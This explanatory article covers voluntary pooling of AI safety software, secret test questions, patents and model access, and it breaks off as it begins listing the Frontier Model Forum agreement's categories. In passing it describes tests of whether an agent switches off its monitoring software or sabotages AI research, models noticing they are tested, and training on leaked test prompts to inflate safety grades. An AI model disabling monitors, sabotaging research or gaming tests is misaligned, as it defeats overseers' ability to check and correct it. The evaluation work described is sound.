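# Voluntary pooling of AI safety tools and model access rights

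## What can be pooled, and how a pledge differs from a licence and a pool

In voluntary pooling of AI safety tools and model access rights, the companies that build AI models ("developers") and the people who test those models put safety software, tests, patents or permission to examine models under common terms. Others can then use them without negotiating a separate agreement each time. Firms in other industries have pooled patents since at least 1856, when three sewing-machine manufacturers formed the first documented patent pool in the United States, according to the textbook chapter *Intellectual Property Pools and Aggregation*. AI developers still do much of their safety work separately, and each decides alone who may examine its models. So far, outsiders have mostly relied on public promises and individually negotiated contracts.

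Take a university group that wants to run one safety test on models from five developers. The test measures whether an AI agent (a model that carries out long computer tasks by itself) switches off the software that monitors it when the monitoring gets in its way. For a fair comparison the group must set every model the same tasks under the same conditions. It needs five things, and they sit in different hands:

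- Software that sets the tasks, records what the model does and grades the record. A public institute or a rival laboratory may have written it, and may already offer it to everyone under an open-source licence.
- Test questions and the answer key. A third-party evaluator, meaning an organisation outside the developer that tests its models, wrote these and keeps them secret.
- Legal permission. Each developer's terms of use may forbid attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and somebody may hold a patent on the testing method.
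- Model access. Only the developer can give this. A customer account reaches the released product with its filters on, while the group would like to test an unreleased version with the filters off.
- Computing power. The group can grade transcripts on its own machines, but the models run on machines that the developers own or rent.

### What the group could demand, and what it could only ask for

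A pledge is a public promise to share something, or not to enforce a right, without a contract with each beneficiary. Most of the scholarship on pledges concerns patents. *Patent Pledges* (Contreras, 2015) describes voluntary, unpaid commitments that patent holders make to the public or a large part of a market. Elon Musk made such a pledge in 2014 when he announced that Tesla, which kept its patents, would not start patent lawsuits against anyone using its technology in good faith.

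If all five developers pledge not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts, the group can run its test through ordinary customer accounts and point to the pledge if a developer objects. It is less certain that a court would enforce the pledge. Contreras argues that courts should enforce pledges on which other people are likely to rely. A later chapter, *Patent pledges as portfolio management tools* (Contreras, 2025), reviews the possible legal grounds, which include contract, competition law and promissory estoppel, which can bind someone to a promise on which another person reasonably relied.

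A promise to provide something is harder to use than a promise to refrain from something, because the beneficiary can't simply go ahead. In November 2026 ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined several governments in the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies committed to permit some independent testing of their models, but according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, nobody yet knows how this will be enforced. The university group could quote the commitment in a letter, but it could not show that it, rather than some other tester, has a claim to a particular model at a particular depth of access by a particular date. Contreras gives a close parallel from the car industry. In 2015 Ford offered to license about 1,650 electric-vehicle patents without committing to a particular fee, which he likens to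 any university's standing invitation to discuss terms. A developer that merely invites applications for research access has made a similarly limited commitment.

A licence is a legal permission with stated scope, conditions and grounds for ending it. Some courts treat a licence as only a promise not to sue, and *The Nature of an Intellectual Property License* (Contreras, 2022) weighs that view against the idea that it is a kind of property right. The drafting matters more to the group than this debate. *License Grant and Scope* explains that the parties must settle what type of rights the licence covers, and which of the holder's rights within that type. A licence for model access must therefore name the models, the tools, the purpose and the period.

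OpenAI announced agreements of this sort with four evaluators in November 2026. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one, under which Transluce's staff work at OpenAI for six weeks and review its internal tests of model behaviour. Another evaluator, Apollo Research, has four months. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Each evaluator can demand what its own agreement grants, but the university group can demand nothing because it is not party to any of them. If it obtained a licence from one developer, it would still have to negotiate four more. If the five licences allowed different depths of access, its results would no longer be comparable, which would defeat the purpose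 of the exercise.

Pledges and licences overlap somewhat. Contreras sorts patent pledges by legal form into unilateral covenants, bilateral commitments and public licences, so a licence that its owner offers to everyone is also a pledge. Open-source software is licensed this way, and the group can hold the owner to the licence's terms.

In a pool, several holders contribute assets or rights under common terms, and one set of rules governs who may use them. The US Patent and Trademark Office defines a patent pool as an agreement between at least two owners to license patents to one another or to outsiders, and the Japan Patent Office's *Patent Pools* (2009) reproduces this definition. By that definition, one developer's access programme is not a pool. A contribution to a pool is also not necessarily a pledge. Drug companies license patents to the Medicines Patent Pool, a charitable body that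 sublicenses them cheaply to makers of generic drugs, but Contreras does not count these contributions as pledges because each sublicence is individually negotiated.

A pool's main appeal is that it replaces many negotiations with a few. If twenty research groups each want access to the models of five developers, they face 100 negotiations. But if each group and each developer signs one agreement with an administrator, the number falls to 25. Patent pools have done this. The ten companies that held the main DVD patents could not agree on a single pool, but the two rival pools they formed cut the number of licences a manufacturer needed from ten to two, as *Intellectual Property Pools and Aggregation* recounts.

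Under a pool, the university group could demand that the administrator apply the published rules to it as to any other applicant. It could only request access from a developer that had stayed out. Holdouts are common. The same chapter cites a study of nine major patent pools, which found that they covered between 10 and 89 per cent of the patents thought necessary for the technology. A gap does less damage to a safety test than to a manufacturer, because the group can still compare four models if one developer stays out, whereas one missing patent can block a product altogether. But the developer that stays out may be the one whose model most needs testing.

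Pools also differ in whom they admit. A commons is open to anyone who accepts its terms, whether or not they contribute. The signatories of the Paris call plan something close to a commons, a public repository of non-sensitive information about AI risk assessments in a standard format, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. A members-only pool benefits only those who join, and usually only those who contribute. According to CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026), companies participating in the Shared AI License Foundation grant each other patent licences, so the foundation looks closer to this type. Some pools fall in between. In the typical patent pool that WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, describes, members use the patents and outsiders can take a standard licence, with the fees going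 to the members.

The university group could demand entry to a commons on the same terms as Google, but to join a members-only pool it would first have to contribute something, and it has no models and probably no patents. Its best chance of joining would be rules that count new test questions or its researchers' time as a contribution.

### Four kinds of contribution

Software, test material, patents and model access behave differently once their owner shares them. Three questions bring most of this out.

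| Contribution | Does one person's use leave less for another? | Does disclosure destroy value? | Must the giver keep doing something after giving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | No | Rarely | Not strictly, though somebody has to maintain it |
| Test material | No, but each use risks a leak | Yes, once it enters training data | Yes: guard it and replace what leaks |
| Patents | No | No, since patents are public documents | Only refrain from suing |
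| Model access | Yes: computing power and staff time | In part: trade secrets can escape | Yes, throughout |

Software is the easiest to pool. The group can copy an evaluation framework without depriving anyone else of it, and the copy keeps working if the author loses interest. Sharing classifiers that detect harmful content requires some caution, because an attacker with a copy of one can practise evading it.

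Test material is just as easy to copy, but copying can make it less useful. If the questions or answers enter a model's training data, the model may score well from memory, a problem researchers call contamination. The group runs its test on machines the developers control, so each run exposes the questions to five companies.

A patent holder who makes a pledge only has to refrain from enforcing the patent. In *Our approach to patents* (2025), OpenAI promised to use its patents only defensively, which requires no engineers or computers. But the university group gains little from this promise, because freedom from patent suits doesn't give anyone access to a model. Contreras lists weaknesses in even this simple kind of promise: people may never hear of it, the holder may withdraw it, or the patent may pass to a new owner.

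Unlike a shared tool, model access is limited and has to be renewed. Assessors at OpenAI receive model checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), source code, training data and conversations with staff, according to OpenAI's announcement as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI also supplies the tools and computing power for Apollo's first stage. An engineer who spends an hour with Apollo cannot spend that hour with the university group. Access to this year's model is also of little use once next year's has replaced it, so the developer has to grant access again. The administrator of a pool of model access must therefore schedule and ration it, even when every member is willing to share.

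### Safety as a public good

Economists sort goods by two tests. A good is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its holder can keep people out. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, set out the four combinations. An oil reserve is a private good, both rivalrous and excludable. Academic journals are a club good, excludable but not rivalrous. Ocean fish are rivalrous and open to all, so Blomquist and colleagues class them as a common good. A public good, such as a stable climate, is neither rivalrous nor excludable. (A commons of software is nothing like a fishery in this respect, since nobody can overfish it.)

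Model access is a private good by these criteria, and a secret test that several developers share is a club good. The lower risk of catastrophe from good testing is a public good, because it protects people who paid nothing for it, including competitors of those who paid. Blomquist and colleagues argue that markets may supply too little safety because a company bears the whole cost of its safety work but captures only part of the benefit. Each company then has a motive to free ride, which means benefiting from others' safety work without paying for any.

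Some invented figures show how free riding works. Suppose the university group's test costs $10 million to develop, and each of the five developers would gain $4 million from having it. The total gain is $20 million, so the test is worth building, but no developer will spend $10 million alone to gain $4 million. If all five share the cost, each pays $2 million and has a net gain of $2 million. But a developer that stays out and waits for the others to publish the test gains the full $4 million. The remaining four then pay $2.5 million each, for a net gain of $1.5 million. With three payers, the net gain drops to about $0.7 million each. With two, each loses $1 million and the project fails.

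A members-only pool deals with free riders by excluding them. A developer without the test then releases a less thoroughly tested model, and the harm from an accident would extend beyond the members. Excluding that developer also saves the members little, since another copy of the test costs almost nothing. A commons avoids that waste but needs someone willing to pay for a test that others can use for free. Sometimes one large developer has enough reason to pay. If it stood to gain $12 million from its own use of the test, it would build the test regardless and could publish it and still come out ahead. Blomquist and colleagues discuss states in this position, using the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group", and the same reasoning applies to companies.

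### Why developers might contribute, and why they might not

Developers share some risks, since a serious accident at one company would bring suspicion and new laws for all of them. They also duplicate each other's work. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, lists testing, incident reports and computing power among the things they could share, and suggests that sharing could reduce risk more than small improvements at individual companies. Joint testing might also catch faults that a company's own staff miss.

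Other motives are more self-interested. Contreras found that companies pledge patents to get others to adopt a technology they favour, to advance a collective goal that also benefits them, to answer the concerns of public authorities, or to support a good cause and gain publicity. All four motives have plausible counterparts in AI. A developer whose evaluation software becomes the common standard has some say over what everyone measures. Public authorities matter too. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI linked its November agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments that six American companies signed in September 2026. A company may reasonably hope that visible cooperation will soften or delay a law.

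Companies also have reasons not to pool. They give up little by sharing old software but a lot by sharing model access, and the other members may sell competing products. Some safety measures also make models more capable, which Blomquist and colleagues call the entanglement of safety and capability, so sharing them can help a rival build a stronger model. Biotechnology has produced no patent pool of commercial significance, and *Intellectual Property Pools and Aggregation* lists among the likely reasons that patent holders want to keep control and fear exposing commercial secrets to collaborators. Both reasons seem to apply more strongly to an unreleased AI model than to a patent, which is already public.

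Liability also deters developers from pooling. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 and that its attorney general cited some 80 incidents as signs of a loss of control. A developer watching such a case may well conclude that sharing records of its own near misses would help the next plaintiff. Competition law is another deterrent, because agreements between rivals attract regulators' attention even when their purpose is safety. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a joint exercise in 2025, but only models already released. Felstead thinks fear of regulators may explain this limit, though reluctance to show a competitor an unfinished product would explain it just as well.

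## Safety software that anyone can copy

Software is the only item on the university group's list that it can often get without asking anyone. An open-source release by a single owner is a kind of pledge, but it becomes a pool once other people add work under common terms. The clearest example in AI safety is the testing framework Inspect. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released it in May 2024.

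### Inspect and its collection of tests

The AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, the framework's documentation, describes three parts of an Inspect test: a dataset of problems and target answers, a solver that gets an answer from the model, and a scorer that grades the answer. In one example, the model has to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag", on an isolated Linux machine. The solver lets the model run commands, look at the results and try again, with up to three submissions and 30 messages. The scorer checks whether the flag appears in what the model submitted. Testers can then read a log of the whole attempt.

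The university group could build its own test in the same way, by replacing the hacking challenge with ordinary office tasks, running a monitoring program on the isolated machine, and writing a scorer that checks whether the program is still running at the end. To test another developer's model, it would change one setting. Inspect works with more than 20 model providers, though the group needs its own account with each one it uses.

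AISI develops Inspect with Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, under the MIT licence, one of the least restrictive in common use. The package page, AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), lists ten releases between 3 and 26 September 2026. More than 240 people have contributed to the core code, according to AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. Some contribute far more than others. One developer with a grant from donors on the funding site Manifund reported 56 accepted changes to Inspect and related projects in seven months.

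Adoption by other testing organisations is better evidence of use than the number of contributors. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains why Apollo Research, an evaluator, abandoned its own framework after a three-month trial. METR, another evaluator, is also moving to Inspect, and *Vivaria*, the page for its older tool, recommends Inspect for new projects. AISI reports that other governments use Inspect too. There is less evidence about how much developers use it for internal testing.

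In 2024, AISI started Inspect Evals, a companion collection of ready-made tests, with the London organisation Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how volunteers added to it. Groups of five to ten engineers spent five weeks converting published tests to Inspect's format under one project manager. The manager and a fellow volunteer reviewed each plan before coding began, and the code afterwards. They also ran a leading model on part of the test and investigated any score that differed from the published one by more than 5 per cent. Such differences were fairly common, because researchers often had not published the exact settings they used.

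The maintainers could not keep this up as the collection grew from about 70 evaluations in mid-2025 to more than 120 by May 2026. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that thorough review made contributing too difficult, and that the tests needed conflicting versions of other software. Since 8 May 2026 the maintainers have accepted no new test code. Authors instead keep the code in their own repositories and submit a short file that points to one fixed version of it. Under Inspect Evals' submission guide, automatic checks confirm that the code exists, and the AI model Claude checks that it matches its description and does nothing malicious, such as stealing passwords. The old quality standards are now only advice. The guide sets no requirement about licences either, so users have to check each author's terms.

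The maintainers have also restricted who may edit the older tests. According to the AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the London nonprofit Generality Labs now runs the collection and accepts code changes only from people it has approved in advance. Everyone else can report faults and upload logs that demonstrate them. Anyone can still copy the tests, and rejected contributors can publish their own version, but other testers would then have to find it and decide which version to trust.

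### Petri and the ROOST classifiers

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 to automate tests that researchers otherwise run by hand. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, such as an AI agent finding evidence of fraud in a company's files. One model, the auditor, holds a long conversation with the model under test, playing the users and simulating the software tools. Another model, the judge, scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception, and people then read the most worrying cases. Anthropic's *Petri* reports a pilot with 14 models and 111 situations, in which Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the lowest-risk model, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.

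A competitor might reasonably distrust that ranking because Anthropic chose which behaviours counted, even though the code is public and OpenAI could check how the judge scored its model. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Anthropic said it wanted others to see Petri's results as neutral. The move makes the field more dependent on one nonprofit, since Meridian Labs also works on Inspect. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in their collection, because a central repository can become a single point of failure and its errors can spread to everyone who uses it.

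Outsiders do benefit from Petri. AISI, for instance, has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. But Dish, a newer add-on, works best for developers. Models often realise they are being tested, so Dish can run the test with the real product's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and surrounding software. The developer already has both, but the university group would have them only if the developer published or shared them.

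OpenAI developed gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of classifiers, with Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST) and others. ROOST is a $27 million nonprofit that builds open-source safety software, according to McKay's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. Most classifiers learn a fixed definition of a violation, such as harassment, during training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains that with these classifiers, the user supplies a written policy along with the message, and the model applies the policy and shows its reasoning. A discussion forum could therefore change its rules without retraining the model.

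OpenAI trained the classifiers itself and published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Outsiders can modify their own copies, but policies are the easiest thing for them to share. OpenAI published policies for protecting teenagers in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). The announcement *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* describes the classifiers as part of a commons that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". This is true of the copies people already have, because the copyright permission in the Apache 2.0 licence is irrevocable. But the licence doesn't oblige OpenAI to update the classifiers when people find ways around them.

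### What the licences allow

The MIT licence, which is only a few paragraphs long, lets anyone use, change, sell and pass on the software as long as they keep the copyright notice and the licence text with it. The owner gives no warranty and accepts no liability. The licence does not mention patents. A court might infer permission to use the owner's patents that cover the software, but a cautious company may want that permission in writing.

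Under Apache 2.0, each contributor gives users a free licence to any of its patents that its contribution would otherwise infringe, alone or in combination with the rest of the software. A defensive termination clause discourages patent suits. Suppose one developer contributes a patented monitoring method to a shared tool, and a second developer uses the tool but then sues a university, claiming that the tool infringes one of its own patents. From the day it files suit, the second developer loses its patent licence for the tool, and the first can sue it for using the monitoring method. The second developer keeps its copyright permission. A company that never contributed to the software can still sue over its own patents, so OpenAI goes too far when it advertises gpt-oss-safeguard as free of patent risk.

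The Linux Foundation's OpenMDW licence (version 1.0, 2025) covers a trained model together with its data, documentation and code. Ordinary software licences don't fit such releases well, partly because it is unclear whether copyright protects model weights. OpenMDW gives permission under copyright, patent, database and trade-secret rights. Its termination clause is harsher than Apache's, because a user who sues over patents in the material loses every right under the licence, unless they are responding to a lawsuit that someone else brought first. The licence would suit a safety classifier released with its training examples.

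Responsible-AI licences add a list of forbidden uses. CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, released with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, forbids uses such as exploiting children and defaming people. Anyone who passes the model on must impose the same restrictions on the next user. The Open Source Initiative maintains the standard definition of open source, which excludes licences that restrict fields of use.

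In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vendrov and Kozak proposed a "viral" safety licence modelled on the GNU General Public License (GPL). Anyone who distributes software containing GPL code must release the whole program under the GPL's terms. The proposed licence would require anyone who built on the licensed code or models, or on work derived from them, to follow certain safety practices, perhaps including an audit by a safety organisation. A committee could rule on violations, with the courts as a last resort.

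| Licence | Condition for passing it on | Patent permission | Limits on use | What ends the permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Keep the notice and licence text | Not explicit | None | No explicit clause |
| Apache 2.0 | Keep notices and mark changed files | Explicit, from each contributor | None | A patent suit over the software ends the patent licence |
| OpenMDW 1.0 | Keep the licence and notices | Explicit | None | A patent suit ends all rights, unless it answers an earlier suit |
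| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | Impose the same use restrictions | Explicit, from each contributor | A list of harmful uses | A patent suit over the model ends the patent licence |
| Proposed viral licence | Impose the same safety duties | Undecided | Users must follow safety practices | Undecided, though a committee could rule on violations |

Vendrov and Kozak argue that because AI researchers mostly build on existing code and models, a condition on widely used code could reach companies that would never sign a safety pledge. Use restrictions are also meant to limit misuse, which is a danger even with testing software. As Abbas and colleagues acknowledge, people could use evaluation tools to make a model better at something harmful.

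Readers of the post doubted that anyone could enforce such a licence. One thought it would be very hard to turn broad principles into terms clear enough for a lawyer to decide whether an employer was obeying them. Another pointed out that large companies avoid GPL software and write their own instead. The post notes that courts have made large companies comply with the GPL and pay damages. One of its authors replied that most of the proposed safety duties would burden a company far less than the GPL, which can stop it from keeping software proprietary.

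The reply is persuasive for duties that a court can check, such as completing a named audit before releasing a model. It is much weaker for a duty to be "beneficial". The GPL is also an imperfect model for testing tools, because its main obligations begin when someone distributes the software, and a developer that tests its models internally distributes nothing. A safety licence would have to apply to internal use, where outsiders would rarely notice a violation. A developer that avoided the licence would lose the tool, so its models might get less testing. A permissive licence is probably better for software that finds faults. Use restrictions make more sense for a tool that could cause harm by itself, such as a program that generates attacks.

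### Who pays to make a tool shareable

A permissive licence does not prevent free riding. Suppose five developers each spend four person-years building much the same testing tool, for a total of 20. One of them could instead spend six and share its tool, using the extra two to remove company-specific parts, write instructions and help new users. The other four would then need only half a person-year each to adapt the tool, and the total would fall to eight. But the developer that shares spends two more person-years than if it had kept the tool private, while the others each save 3.5.

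In this example, sharing means more work for the developer whatever the others do. If nobody else shares, it spends six person-years instead of four. If somebody else shares, it could have spent only half a person-year by not sharing. The table shows how other arrangements would change its workload, in person-years.

| Arrangement | Developer deciding whether to share | Each of the other four | Outside funder | Total |
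|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone builds alone | 4 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| One shares a polished tool | 6 | 0.5 | 0 | 8 |
| One publishes its code as it stands | 4.2 | 2 | 0 | 12.2 |
| Users do half a year of the sharer's work each | 4 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| All five split the cost | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 | 8 |
| A public body builds the tool | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 8.5 |

Publishing the code as it stands takes the owner only 0.2 person-years in the table, but each user then spends two person-years getting it to work. This still saves the group 7.8 person-years, and may help explain why so much research code is public but hard to use.

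The sharer breaks even if each user saves it half a person-year of work. Apollo's experience makes such help plausible. Apollo expected Inspect's developers to build features that would have taken Apollo months, and it planned to contribute improvements in return. It also worried about having less control over the design and waiting longer for the features it wanted. The MIT licence does not oblige Apollo to contribute anything, so a developer that shared its tool could not count on this help.

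To split the cost equally, each of the other four would have to pay the sharer the equivalent of 1.1 person-years. They would need a contract, and probably a members-only pool instead of the commons. This problem didn't arise for Inspect because a government paid for it. Nobody paid Anthropic to publish Petri, but Anthropic needed the tool for its own models, so publishing it may have added little cost. Anthropic may also have valued the reputation, or the chance to influence how others test.

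Maintenance adds to the sharer's loss each year. If supporting outside users takes an extra half person-year annually, the loss grows from two person-years to four after four years. A one-off grant for building the tool would not cover this ongoing work.

### What free code still lacks

Inspect Evals was short of money for maintenance in 2025. Its maintainers at Arcadia Impact asked AISI to fund three full-time posts, but the contract for September to November covered only 1.2. They estimated that they had less than two-thirds of the engineering time they needed to respond promptly to bug reports and proposed changes. Donors promised $50,000 to cover the shortfall. One of them, Apollo's chief executive Marius Hobbhahn, argued that a large funder should provide hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Staff at AISI and its American counterpart also reported quality problems. Users did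 not trust some of the tests and checked the code themselves, duplicating work that sharing should have saved.

Developers face similar problems with other open safety tools. In November 2024 Mozilla and Columbia University brought more than 45 specialists to San Francisco for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers often build tools that duplicate each other or do not work together, and struggle to keep them up to date as people find new uses for AI. For example, medical speech-to-text systems have added racial comments and imaginary treatments to patients' records. A general filter for harmful content might catch the comments but would probably miss the treatments.

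François and colleagues also found few safety tests that cover several languages, and few ways for the communities most affected by AI to take part in safety work. Open licences help somewhat, since a group in Kenya could write a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard in Swahili without asking OpenAI. The group would still need Swahili examples to test the classifier on, and people who know which expressions are insulting in which settings.

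Poor documentation makes it hard to reuse even a well-known test. Abbas and colleagues found that incomplete descriptions of testing methods made published results hard to reproduce. AISI's Engineering Playbook addresses a related gap by describing what serious testing requires besides Inspect, including a safe place to run untrusted code, a way to manage and audit requests to model providers, and enough computing power to host large models. The playbook may save other teams from having to work out these requirements themselves, but they still have to pay for the computing power.

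A desktop computer with 100 gigabytes of free disk space and 32 gigabytes of memory can handle most of the tests in Inspect Evals. Running the models can cost more. Volunteers checking a new test against published results often ran only 10 to 20 per cent of the questions, or stopped at $100, so they could miss rare but important failures.

Software also can't give testers information that a developer withholds. François and colleagues note that some closed models don't provide the probability scores that testers need for certain standard measures of accuracy. Abbas and colleagues had a similar difficulty with tests whose owners keep the questions secret. Each owner restricted access differently, and the maintainers of Inspect Evals struggled to get results on these tests.

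## Tests and threat information that lose value when disclosed

The owners of the secret tests that troubled the maintainers of Inspect Evals have good reasons for secrecy. Published tests can contaminate models' training data and make later scores unreliable, and some test material is dangerous in itself. Pooling such material means letting people benefit from it without seeing it.

### How a leak inflates a score

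Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model can really answer half of them. If 30 of the questions leaked into its training data and it memorised the answers, it gets those 30 right and half of the remaining 70, which makes 65 per cent instead of 50. As a formula, with ability and score in per cent:

score = (1 − leaked share) × true ability + leaked share × 100

For this model, that is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 100 = 65.

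Weak models gain the most from a leak. The same leak adds 24 points to the score of a model with a true ability of 20, but only 3 points to one with a true ability of 90. It can also reverse a ranking, since a competitor that never saw the questions and can answer 60 per cent of them will score lower than the first model.

A tester can estimate how much of a test has leaked by adding new questions of the same difficulty. If the model scores 65 per cent on the old questions and 50 per cent on the new ones, it has gained 15 of the 50 points that memory could have added, so about 30 per cent of the old questions have leaked. Small leaks are hard to detect this way because, with 100 questions of each kind, chance alone produces a gap of 7 points or more about a third of the time.

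MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* warns that a developer may store the questions testers send and later train on them by accident. The model may then memorise refusals to those questions. It looks safe on the wording it has seen but may still fail when a user asks for the same thing in other words.

Besides causing contamination, disclosing a test can help people do harm. A good test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon has to ask about the steps that matter and have a correct answer key, so the test itself could help someone make one. A collection of attacks that defeat a model's safeguards is useful to attackers as well as testers.

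These two reasons call for different precautions. A tester can publish an ordinary question after replacing it, but a question about weapons stays dangerous even after it stops being a good test. Developers are the main contamination risk, but a large developer with good security may be among the safer places to keep dangerous material.

### A neutral host for secret questions

In October 2024, MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks, held an online workshop with Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups. Partnership on AI's *AI Safety in Practice* reports that participants discussed keeping part of each test private so that developers could not train their models to pass it. The participants worried that a model tailored to a public test would give a false sense of security.

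MLCommons does this with AILuminate, a test of how chatbots respond to prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. Several suppliers wrote the prompts. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* explains that they produced more than twice the number needed, which MLCommons split into a practice test and a hidden official test. Each has 12,000 prompts per language, or 1,000 for each hazard. Because the two sets are balanced, a system should score about the same on both. A much better practice score suggests that somebody trained it on the practice prompts.

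MLCommons' *Technical Users* sets out four versions of the test:

| Version | Prompts | Terms for the prompts | What grades the responses | Can users publish results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 | Open Creative Commons licence | Open-source model | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | MLCommons' own licence | Open-source model | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | MLCommons' own licence | MLCommons' private model | No |
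| Official | 12,000 | Confidential | MLCommons' private model | Yes |

A developer that takes the official test receives an overall grade and a grade for each hazard. These results are public, but the test prompts are secret, so the developer doesn't receive the ones it failed. It also doesn't receive a copy of the model that graded it. A developer with a poor grade for self-harm therefore has to use the practice prompts to work out what went wrong. It can't challenge the grading of a particular response, although MLCommons offers to investigate when official and practice grades differ widely.

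Secrecy matters because a system that has learned from leaked prompts can earn a better grade without becoming safer on new ones. MLCommons compares each system with a reference system based on small, openly available models. A system that gives more than 1.5 times as many unacceptable responses as the reference gets "Fair", and one that gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many gets "Good", which MLCommons regards as the minimum acceptable level. If 30 per cent of the prompts leaked and a system that gave 1.6 times as many learned to handle all of those safely, its ratio would fall to 1.12 and its grade would rise from "Fair" to "Good".

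MLCommons also controls what people may say about the results. Its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines*, in the version online in November 2025, forbid anyone to publish results from the demo or practice tests. A system's owner may discuss them internally if it labels them unofficial. Anyone citing official results must state the version, language and date, and may compare them only with results from the same version and language. The ban on publishing practice results stops a company from training on the practice prompts and advertising its score, but it also restricts critics. If the university group ran the practice test on five models and found one far worse than the rest, the guidelines would forbid it to publish that finding. The technical page has a narrower rule that bars publishing results from the online practice test under MLCommons' name and trademark, so it is unclear whether the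 group could publish without the name.

A host has to be trustworthy as well as discreet. Employees of AI companies help to develop MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark, but MLCommons says that its directors and officers owe their duties to the organisation, and that nobody, including its members, gets the data used to train its grader. ARC Prize, which runs a series of reasoning tests, has rules that another host could copy. Its sponsors get no unpublished test data, however much they give, and staff with a financial interest in a laboratory take no part in decisions about testing it.

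MLCommons has also argued that developers have little or no long-term incentive to cheat, but that incentive may grow as the grades become more important. In February 2026, MLCommons' *AILuminate Global Assurance* announced a programme that would let developers run private tests before release, first for practice and then officially, and would summarise the results in a risk label. If customers came to look for that label, developers would have a reason to prepare for the test rather than reduce the hazards.

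The main obstacle for the university group is that its test follows an agent through a long task, while AILuminate used only single prompts in 2025. MLCommons was also not accepting tests from outsiders that year. The group would need to find a different host or host the test itself.

### Keeping the questions from the developer

Even an official test can be exposed to the developer, because its prompts often pass through the developer's own servers. Testers have relied on contracts and on promises not to keep records. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes an alternative that Google tried in August 2026. The tester's prompts and a Gemini Flash Lite model ran together in a sealed computing environment. Cryptographic checks let each side confirm that Google could not see the prompts and that the tester could not see the model's weights.

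MLCommons and the Singapore AI Safety Institute supplied unpublished prompts, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Isaac and colleagues think double-blind evaluation will be most useful for sensitive tests, such as tests of hacking ability or government tests. It seems better than relying on a promise not to look at the prompts. However, the evaluation ran in a Google Cloud product, so the testers depended on Google's technology for proof that Google could not see them. One pilot with a model from Google's lightest range also doesn't show that the method works for a large agent that needs many tools.

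### Tiers and replacement

Test owners can share different amounts of information with different recipients. Anyone can download AILuminate's demo prompts, people can ask for its practice set, and only the host holds the official set. Owners of dangerous tests can divide up results in the same way. The public might learn that a model crossed a threshold, while a government or a trusted evaluator sees which tasks it completed. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series by a network of government evaluators, recommends giving people enough information to understand the results, trust them and use them responsibly. A tester can often do that by describing its methods, the number of questions and the model's settings, without publishing any questions.

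Used questions also need replacing. MLCommons plans to replace prompts from time to time and ties every score to a version of the test. Replacement limits the damage from leaks but makes progress harder to track, because a higher grade on a new version could mean a safer model or an easier test. Keeping some old questions in each new version would help show which, though those questions would have more time to leak.

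Tests lose value even when nobody leaks them. In June 2026, Chris Meserole told a US House committee that many public tests of hacking ability were becoming too easy to distinguish between models (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Anthropic's Mythos had completed every task in one widely used set. The pool therefore has to keep paying for new questions, as an open-source project does for maintenance.

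### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Warnings about attacks are harder to share than test scores because the recipient usually needs the details to fix the problem. The main arrangement for sharing them is a members-only pool run by the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The six companies fund the Forum through fees and their representatives sit on its board, according to the Forum's *Our mission*.

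In March 2025 all its members signed an agreement to share safety information about their most advanced models. Lawyers and technical staff had spent about a year on its scope and legal protections. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

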